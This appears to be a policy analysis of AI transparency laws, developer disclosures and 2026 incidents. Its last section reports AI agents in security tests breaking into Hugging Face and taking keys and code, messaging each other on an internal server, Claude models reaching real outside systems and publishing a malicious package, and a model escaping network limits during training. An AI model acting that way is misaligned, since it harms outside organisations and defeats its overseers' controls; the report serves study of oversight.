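Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It requires the same summaries on internal use and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a safety framework begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026) gives maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first annual incident report, anonymised like California's, is due in January 2029,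 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Illinois adds the audit requirement that California dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with its framework and reporting duties. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying or require the work to be done on its premises. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Readers would learn, at most once a year, whether the developer had filed its confidential summaries properly, but not what the summaries contained.

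All these state laws could be short-lived. Axios noted that President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### The federal framework and the Accord

At the federal level, the United States has voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the result is a licensing system in practice. The article's evidence included the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks.

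The framework's reporting rules are confidential, so only a small group can check what they require. Officials completed the framework on 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

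Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and posted it publicly on his social network. "Super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

The Accord passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) commit companies to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment" and to make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes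 any problems.

A company's board learns what its monitoring and its auditor have found, but none of the four layers obliges the company to tell the public or the government. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later, and a company that has already hired an auditor would find it easier to publish the findings.

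### Who sees the reports

| Instrument | What developers report before release | Recipient and deadline | Public or confidential | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Current and planned training, security, red-team results | Commerce Department, ongoing | Confidential | October 2023; revoked January 2025 | None specified in the order |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | That a model meets or will meet the threshold | European Commission, two weeks | Confidential notice; public list of models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
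| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework, model report, serious incidents | AI Office; incidents in 2 to 15 days | Mostly confidential; some public summaries | July 2025 | Voluntary, but supports compliance with the Act |
| SB 53 (California) | Internal-use risk summaries, critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services; three months, 15 days | Confidential; anonymised annual report | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
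| RAISE Act (New York) | The same, plus company registration | Department of Financial Services; three months, 72 hours | Confidential; public list of companies and anonymised report | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same as California, plus annual audits from 2028 | Emergency management agency and attorney general; three months, 72 hours | Confidential; redacted audit and anonymised report | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
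| Federal framework | Access to the model, up to 30 days before release | Federal government | Confidential, including the rules | August 2026 | Unpublished |
| White House Accord | Results of internal controls and audits | The company's own board | No duty to publish | September 2026 | None |

The table shows that reporting before release goes mostly to governments. Under the Accord, the main exception, the information goes to even fewer people. The EU's list of models and New York's list of companies are the only public entries that could name anyone before a release, and neither would show how a run was going. No instrument requires a developer to report its log-perplexity or compute allocation to anyone.

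### The argument over confidentiality

California's legislators had to justify the secrecy because the state constitution protects access to official documents. In the last section of SB 53, they found that publishing incident reports, internal-use assessments or warnings from staff might endanger people or interfere with the response to an incident. This is a sensible reason to withhold, for example, a description of an unfixed security hole, but a weaker reason to withhold the mere fact that an incident occurred or to keep a report secret after the company has fixed the fault.

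The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted further protection. In the floor analysis, they object that even a confidential filing creates a target for criminals and foreign adversaries, and that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. In support, they quote an expert group convened by the governor, which advised disclosing specific vulnerabilities carefully, with advance notice to those who can fix them. But in the same passage, the group accepts that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security. This supports delaying dangerous details and publishing the rest earlier, which is closer to what advocates of live disclosure want than to permanent secrecy.

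Confidentiality can also make reports more candid, since a company has less to lose by admitting a problem to an official than to its customers. An exemption from public records law lets officials refuse requests for the reports, but it doesn't forbid them to warn people about an incident. The public then depends on officials to recognise the danger and warn them.

The main reply is that secrecy favours incumbents. In September 2026, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the federal framework. Smaller and open-source developers had largely missed the preview. By Stan's account, the coalition argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories because only they know what reviewers will look for.

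This argument is convincing about secret rules, because developers can't follow rules they can't see. It applies less directly to secret reports, because a small company doesn't need to read OpenAI's incident reports to write its own. Secret reports do risk unequal treatment, because if the regulator's response is also confidential, outsiders can't tell whether it has excused a large company for something it would punish in a small one. Publishing the rules and the regulator's decisions would address most of these problems without revealing anything technical.

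When Anthropic supported SB 53, it wrote to legislators that without the law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If companies obey it, a shared legal duty removes that temptation whether or not the reports are public.

### Whether developers comply

Confidential reporting makes it hard to measure how well developers comply with the law. Nobody outside the Office of Emergency Services can count the summaries it has received. Compliance is easier to check when developers must publish the information, and the rules on publishing training data information offer an early indication of how developers behave when a law leaves them room for interpretation.

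California has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites since January 2026 under AB 2013, an older law that CalMatters describes in its record of SB 53. The law calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets but doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. xAI sued the state in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

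The EU has a similar rule with a more precise template. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for the training data summaries that the AI Act has required since August 2025. By March 2026 they had found none from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had posted a paragraph or two about data among their other documents. Of the five summaries the researchers could assess, mostly from open-source developers, four passed and Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. The Swiss model Apertus got top marks throughout.

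If small research teams could fill in the template, cost does not explain why much richer companies had not done so. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies were exploiting the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not enforce it. They advocate the rule, and Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, supported their research, but anyone can verify that a company has not published a document.

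The finding may not fully apply to safety reports, because training data are unusually sensitive while copyright holders are suing over them, and because the survey ended five months before the Commission could impose fines. Still, it suggests that large developers will disclose as little as they can when a duty has no penalty behind it, which is a bad sign for the Accord. In the American states, where the penalties are real but small, much will depend on whether officials ask questions when a report is thin or missing.

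## What developers have published about models still in training

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published more about their unfinished work than any law required. On 17 September, Anthropic released figures on the share of its research done by AI and on where its compute goes. On 22 November, OpenAI released a history of its models' log-perplexity since GPT-3.5, including a score for a model it had not yet released. Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had postponed its next big training run.

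All three disclosures came out of a debate about slowing AI development. In a September essay, Amodei had called on the leading developers to coordinate on a slower pace, which he calls "pacing the frontier". A coordinated slowdown requires something to measure, and both companies were proposing possible measures. The disclosures therefore show what a company will publish to promote a policy, which may be quite different from what it would publish routinely every month.

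### Anthropic's three measurements

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* defines three things to track: how far AI is building the next version of itself, how well people can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on the company's systems, and how the company allocates its compute.

The first measurement separates research in which AI collaborates with people from research that AI leads. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) defines leading as making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Anthropic said its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This percentage depends on what counts as one piece of work and on who judges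 whether the person or the model led it. Fixing a bug and choosing a new architecture may each count once. The 26% figure is therefore hard to interpret, but a rise to 50% under the same definition would be informative.

Anthropic measures oversight because its agents now delegate work. An agent may split a job into dozens of tasks for sub-agents, so one instruction from a person can lead to many actions that nobody reads. Charnock and colleagues similarly wanted companies to say how many changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. A common weakness of such measures is that counting the actions somebody checked is much easier than establishing that the check would have caught a problem.

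Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic suggested that such figures could support rules that reserve some compute for safety or cap the share available to AI research agents. It did not propose a limit on its own total compute.

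A share can be misleading when the total changes. For example, a company might use 200,000 chips for research, including 12,000 (6%) for safety. If it then rents another 100,000 chips for a 90-day pretraining run, the safety share drops to 4%, although no safety experiment has stopped. Anyone comparing a week before the run with a week during it would conclude that the company had cut its commitment by a third. Publishing the totals in chip-hours would prevent this mistake, and averaging over a quarter would make it less likely.

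The company also has to decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company could improve its figure by reclassifying such work without changing how it uses compute. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these metrics from inside the company. It chose to measure compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

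Anthropic published the July figures 59 days after the week they describe, so they do not count as live disclosure. They were still useful, because shares of compute probably change slowly enough for a two-month-old figure to inform policy debate. Anthropic said it would expect all its numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing.

Anthropic was much less open about the evidence for how fast its research is speeding up. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

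### OpenAI's log-perplexity history

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models on the same code, which was kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures. They look close together, so it helps to convert them to probabilities. Raising e to the power of minus the score gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct next token.

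| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50 to 51% |

Researchers can match scores to abilities only after they have seen both. A score rising from 40% to 47%, for example, does not sound like the difference between GPT-4 and a model that produces new mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

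Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the decline in log-perplexity sped up sevenfold in February 2026, from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Someone following these scores as OpenAI's engineers recorded them would have seen the acceleration as it happened, but the public didn't learn of it until late November.

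The bend in the curve is uncertain. Thirteen models are few for locating a breakpoint, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If the test set contains recent code, newer models may also predict it better partly because their training data covers programming libraries released after the older models were trained.

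Broader measures of ability do not show the same bend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in a research note of 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Reasoning at length before answering can make up for a weaker base model. Log-perplexity does not measure this effect, but ECI and MCI, the two capability indices METR compared it with, do. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

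Nearly all the scores are for models that were already on sale. The exception is the unreleased internal model, which scored better than GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest public model. That score is the closest OpenAI has come to live disclosure, but it is a single number for a base model, published without a compute figure or training curve.

Pachocki writes that publishing even this much "took some consideration" because of what competitors would learn, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the concern. Mowshowitz agrees that publishing had a real competitive downside. The choice of test probably limited that downside, because the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase and a rival cannot simply run its own model on it to see who is ahead. This also makes the figures less useful to everyone else.

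### The proposed common limits

In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki proposes using log-perplexity to set limits as well as to provide information. Developers would promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would first have to agree on a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software or people read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

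He wants a limit tied to general ability for two reasons. First, he does not know which capabilities will emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, and says developers may not be testing for them today. A limit on a specific ability, such as writing malware, would miss an ability nobody had thought to test. Second, he expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models improve, because models will more often recognise that they are being tested or trained.

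A limit on how low a model's log-perplexity may go would need some form of live disclosure. Log-perplexity falls during training, so a model can cross the limit halfway through a run, months before release. The company would have to measure each checkpoint and stop in time, and its rivals would want to see the measurements before they agreed to stop too. Engineers can forecast the crossing from the log-perplexity curve, much as they can forecast when a run will pass 10^26 FLOP.

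Supporters like log-perplexity because it captures better methods as well as bigger computers. A METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, called it a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Unlike a log-perplexity cap of 0.70, a cap of 10^26 FLOP permits more capable models every year as methods improve.

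The main problem is that a company facing a limit wants a high log-perplexity, whereas one publishing the score to impress people wants a low one. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argues that it is surely easy to raise a model's log-perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Suppose a company makes its model slightly less confident, so that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.50. The model still ranks the possible tokens in the same order, so its first choice never changes, but log-perplexity rises by ln(0.50/0.45) ≈ 0.11, more than the difference between 0.76 and 0.68.

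An auditor who knew about this trick could undo it by readjusting the confidence before scoring. Leaving certain kinds of text out of the training data would be harder to catch. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game than the log-perplexity of a base model, but he agrees that a company could trivially game that too by sabotaging its score on a known dataset.

A limit on pretraining would also leave post-training unrestricted. Pretraining scores barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so a company could have complied with a limit just below GPT-4's score and still made almost all the progress of those years. Davidmanheim considers any limit that covers only pretraining fundamentally insufficient. Stein-Perlman adds that companies would keep improving their methods while paused at the limit, and that they have no good way to establish when it is safe to continue.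 He would rather cap compute directly or make companies wait before deploying new models.

OpenAI staff replied to critics that the company had not made a specific proposal, and Pachocki's mention of "other measurements" leaves room for limits on post-training. He called for shared standards on how to test models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range and how to challenge their safety cases before the models are first used. That call does not depend on an exact threshold and might be a better place to start.

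### Making scores comparable

For any common limit, the companies would have to correct for their different tokenizers. Take a text of 1,000 bytes, the units in which computers store text. One company's tokenizer cuts it into 200 tokens, and its model has a log-perplexity of 2.0 nats per token (a nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms). Another company's tokenizer cuts the same text into 250 tokens, and its model scores 1.6 nats per token. The totals are equal:

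200 × 2.0 = 400 nats

250 × 1.6 = 400 nats

The two models predicted the text equally well, but the second looks 20% better per token.

The remedy is to divide by the number of bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = (tokens × log-perplexity) / (bytes × ln 2)

Both models score 0.4 nats per byte, or 0.58 bits per byte. Engineers already know the token count and file size, so the correction takes one line of code.

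A common limit could be badly unfair if it isn't adjusted for differences between tokenizers. Suppose everyone agreed to stop at 0.70 nats per token. A company whose tokenizer makes 25% more tokens than another's from the same text would reach that score when its total error equalled 0.70 × 1.25 = 0.875 on the other company's scale. If the other company were OpenAI, the limit would stop its competitor not far beyond the level of GPT-4 but let OpenAI continue to 0.70. OpenAI's staff have said that correcting for this is not hard, which is true, but Davidmanheim objects that people who propose a rule in good faith should explain the adjustments it needs to be fair, not leave that to others.

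Choosing the text is harder. A model trained mostly on code will do well on code, while one trained on many languages may do better on Swahili and worse on Python. Models also predict better when they can see more of the preceding text, so every company would have to use the same length of preceding text. If the companies published the test text, it would soon end up in training data, and scores would improve because models had memorised it. If one company kept it private, the others could not use it. A trusted recipient could keep a secret collection of new texts and score every company's checkpoints on it, which would solve both problems if the companies were willing to give the recipient access.

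Mowshowitz wants Anthropic, Google and the other developers to publish their scores now, even if nobody can compare them between companies, because he thinks the trend within one company's family of models matters most at first. This seems right for tracking the speed of progress, since OpenAI's 2026 acceleration is informative even without competitors' figures. A common limit, however, would need figures from every company.

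### What log-perplexity misses

Even with a perfect common text, a better score would not always identify the more accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this mathematically and finds that when a model becomes more confident, perplexity favours it only if its accuracy rises to match. The required rise can be small or even negative, as a test of ten yes-or-no questions illustrates. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, so it gets nine right. Model B gives the right answer 0.95 on eight questions and 0.4 on the other two, so it gets eight right. The average errors are:

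A: (9 × 0.51 + 1 × 0.92) / 10 ≈ 0.55

B: (8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.92) / 10 ≈ 0.22

Model B has a far better score but makes twice as many mistakes. A difference this large is unlikely between two well-trained base models on a long text, but small differences between companies' scores could easily make the worse model look better.

Log-perplexity leaves out post-training and also what Raschka calls the harness, the surrounding software that lets a model apply its knowledge. OpenAI notes that writing out a chain of reasoning does not reduce log-perplexity, although such reasoning does much to help current models solve hard problems. The score also doesn't measure behaviour, so a model that deceives its testers could have the same log-perplexity as one that does not.

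Raschka is nevertheless fascinated by how well the measure still tracks the performance people experience. It is probably most useful to the public as a warning that the underlying models have started to improve faster, so people know to look more closely.

### Amodei's delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

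This is the kind of information Belfield wanted companies to share before a run, but it lacks the details that would let anyone check it. Anthropic had not announced the original start date, so outsiders could not see that it had slipped. Companies also postpone training runs because chips arrive late or experiments give disappointing results, and outsiders cannot distinguish those delays from delays for safety. If Anthropic had filed a notice in the summer with its planned dates, the public could at least have confirmed the six-week delay, though not the reasons for it.

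Still, the statement probably deserves some trust. Anthropic had become a listed company less than two weeks earlier, and listed companies risk being sued if they mislead investors about their next product.

In the essay, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. Two weeks is long enough for Anthropic to publish a notice that training has ended, and for outsiders to ask questions before Anthropic uses the model to help develop its successor. Without such a notice, only Anthropic knows when the 14 days begin.

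### The case for publishing training compute

Shortly afterwards, Our World in Data, a research group that publishes statistics on global problems, made a simpler proposal. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Hannah Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argue that companies should have to publish how much compute they use to train their models. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said his company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Amodei, who wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on". The companies already have these figures and could release them at once.

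The argument starts from the two main causes of AI progress, compute and know-how. More compute requires chips from a handful of factories, and electricity that local grids may not be able to supply. New factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build, and local opposition can delay them further. If most progress has come from compute, these limits might eventually slow it. Know-how has no such limits, so if most progress has come from better methods, capabilities could keep improving rapidly and leave governments little time to react.

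Bachler and colleagues compare this to the Industrial Revolution. People living through it could see that output was growing, but they could not tell how far it would grow without knowing whether the growth came from longer hours and more workers or from better machines. Growth from longer hours is limited because a day has only 24 of them, while machines can keep improving.

Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on AI models, estimates training compute from outside the companies that train the models, and most of the figures in Our World in Data's chart are indirect estimates of this kind. They can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. For the 90-day example run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, an error of that size in either direction gives a range from 10^25 to 9.3 × 10^27. The lower figure is only just at the European threshold and well below the Californian one. Epoch AI has estimated that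 the training compute of leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year up to 2024, so a factor of 30 is more than two years of growth. These estimates can show the trend over decades but cannot explain why OpenAI's log-perplexity started to fall so fast in February 2026.

The companies' own compute figures would help a great deal, but they need a clear definition. A company could count only the final pretraining run, or it could also include post-training, failed attempts, small experiments and the compute used to generate training data with other models. The choice matters more now that post-training contributes so much, because a company that counted only pretraining could move work to reinforcement learning and report a lower figure while using more compute overall.

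This is a strong case for disclosure, but not specifically for live disclosure. A historian of technology or a government planning its electricity supply needs accurate totals and can wait until the model goes on sale. A notice during the run would matter mainly to people who need to act before the model is finished, such as an official deciding whether a legal threshold applies.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

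The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they build their main model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The leading developers scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release.

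The fall from 58 exaggerates the decline, because the researchers added harder indicators and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But some companies clearly became more closed. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, partly because it published no technical report for its Llama 4 models.

A company gets the same point on the index whether it publishes a fact during training or months later, so IBM could have earned its 95 without publishing anything before release. The index also predates the disclosures of autumn 2026. OpenAI's log-perplexity history and Anthropic's compute shares might not raise either company's score by much, because they mostly concern trends across models or the company as a whole. They do suggest that a company can be open about one subject and closed about the rest.

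The researchers suggest that companies in the middle of the rankings have little reason to climb higher because they have already avoided the embarrassment of a very low score. If they are right, rankings can bring the worst performers up to an average level but will not lead any company to publish a live training curve.

### Models trained in public view

Some organisations have already published live training curves, or something close to them, for models well behind the frontier.

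BLOOM was the first large example. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained this 176-billion-weight model on a French public supercomputer from 11 March to 6 July 2022. Anyone could watch the loss curve online during training, and an automated social media account posted progress updates. The engineers also kept a public diary of problems. One or two of the 384 chips failed in a typical week, a software bug and full disks each caused hours of delay, and the loss jumped once before recovering.

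Meta had much more trouble training OPT-175B, a model of almost the same size. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, and when the loss diverged, engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. These details are public because Meta released the team's logbook, more than 100 pages of notes by the engineers on duty, with the model in May 2022, months after the run had ended. The logbook is unusually frank, and the engineers may have written more freely because nobody outside was reading it at the time.

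Since 2024, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI has released the training data, code, logs and hundreds of intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models, so outsiders can study how a model changed during training. It publishes most of this material when it releases the finished model.

Marin, a project that Stanford researchers launched in 2025, publishes the most about its models during training. Anyone who wants to run an experiment first posts the question and the plan on a public page, then submits the code for review. Once the run starts, its measurements appear on a public dashboard in real time. Failed experiments stay on the record along with successful ones. In autumn 2025, Marin finished training a model with 32 billion weights, its largest up to then, on about 6.4 trillion tokens. The loss kept spiking during the run, and when milder remedies failed, the team changed part of the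 model's architecture and continued training from the existing weights. Outsiders could see the spikes and read the team's discussion of how to fix them.

The Swiss model Apertus, whose training data summary got top marks from Blankvoort and colleagues, took more compute to train than any of these, although it has fewer weights than BLOOM or OPT-175B. Its makers trained the biggest version, with 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens and released the code and intermediate checkpoints. The usual formula gives the compute:

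6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 90-day example run would use about 50 times as much. By the same formula, it would use about 250 times as much as Marin's 32-billion-parameter model and 800 times as much as BLOOM.

Engineers and scientists have used these records. Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and colleagues calculated from BLOOM's electricity use that powering the chips during training emitted about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that counting equipment and idle time roughly doubled the total. Stas Bekman, who led the engineering of BLOOM's training, later wrote a free handbook that directs readers to public logbooks so that other teams can learn from the failures recorded there. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Jacob Springer and colleagues (2025) compared two checkpoints of a small OLMo model, which they could not have done with the final model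 alone. After the same further training, the checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion.

None of these uses depended much on fast publication. The carbon estimate and the OLMo study would have been just as good with records released a year after the run. People who followed BLOOM or Marin live could offer advice, and Marin invites outsiders to propose and run experiments. But there is little sign that officials, journalists or the wider public used a live curve to make a decision. They had no obvious decision to make, because nobody needed to prepare for BLOOM as they might for a model that can break into computer networks.

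These runs show that live publication is technically easy. The dashboards are ordinary engineering tools set to public, and a small university team can maintain them. The runs also show that outsiders can tolerate messy interim data. BLOOM and Marin both had visible problems but still produced working models, and the people watching mostly treated loss spikes as engineering puzzles.

These examples are weak evidence of how a company would behave with billions of dollars at stake. BigScience, the Allen Institute and Marin wanted other people to copy their methods, which a commercial laboratory would consider the main drawback of openness. They used public or donated computers and had no lead to protect. Meta is a company, but OPT-175B was an attempt to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced two years earlier. Meta's later record in the Transparency Index suggests that it did not stay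 as open once competition was closer.

A spike on Marin's dashboard also costs nobody any money. If Anthropic published the same curve, investors might sell its shares before the engineers knew whether the spike mattered, and customers might put off signing contracts. The company would have a reason to train more cautiously, or to tune the run so that the public curve looked smooth. No open project has yet trained a model under that kind of pressure.

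## Incidents during development and how long the public waited to hear of them

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which models in training or testing got into computers they had no permission to use. The companies' accounts include enough dates to work out how long the public waited to hear of most of these cases. Each wait includes the time the company took to notice the incident and the time it then took to tell the public. A disclosure rule directly shortens only the second part.

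### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for the answers to the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took access keys, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

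On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible. It had already informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

OpenAI published its own dated account on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report. A security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents. On 20 July they connected the agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI told the public. The public learned whose models were responsible ten days after the break-in began, and OpenAI itself did not know for the first nine days.

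OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier signs that the company missed. Agents started leaving each other messages on an internal server on 12 May. In late May, an internal team saw some of this activity and also saw agents using the internet, which they should not have been able to access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the server crashed, OpenAI opened a security incident. It resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the break-in, because the leaders handling the incident did not understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. The account of events before 7 July comes from OpenAI alone, because it asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's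 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

If OpenAI had been required to publish a short notice on 6 July that agents in a security test had taken over an internal server and reached the internet, Hugging Face would have had an obvious company to call when it discovered an AI agent in its systems a week later, though it would not have known beforehand that it was the next target. The notice might have had a larger effect inside OpenAI. Whoever wrote it would have had to ask other teams what they had seen, and might have heard about the observations from late May before testing resumed. A public deadline is harder to ignore than an internal reporting rule, but a good internal rule could achieve the same thing without publication.

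### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's notice of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which a Claude model had got into the real systems of an outside organisation. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a test environment run by Irregular, an evaluation firm. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the environment was connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was not.

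In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where it stayed for about an hour and was run by 15 real systems.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, six days after finding the incidents. The earliest incident happened in April, so the public heard of it 91 to 120 days later. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

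Almost all of this delay came before Anthropic knew, so a duty to disclose promptly would not have shortened it. OpenAI's disclosure did shorten it, because it prompted Anthropic to search, and Anthropic found the incidents within a day. This is the clearest evidence from the 2026 cases that a prompt public notice changed what somebody did. If OpenAI had published its team's observations in late May, Anthropic might have searched nearly two months sooner, and the organisations could have replaced their stolen passwords. A confidential report to a regulator would have had this effect only if officials had passed the warning on.

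Evaluators can use such warnings too. In August, OpenAI reported that one of its models had also got into a real website during an Irregular test. As in one of Anthropic's cases, the fictional target had the name of a real site, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. A warning from whichever company found this fault first would have helped the other.

### The September training pause

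On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training was doing search tasks on a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

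OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes a report in which the company admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The public knew about the incident by 26 September, six days after it happened. Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI published a fuller account on 23 October, and *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's new policy the same day.

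A faster notice could have helped the chatbot's operator check what the model had done there, and prompted other developers to test their own restrictions. It would also have let outsiders ask why OpenAI was still training its other top models. It could not have stopped the run, which ended within three hours.

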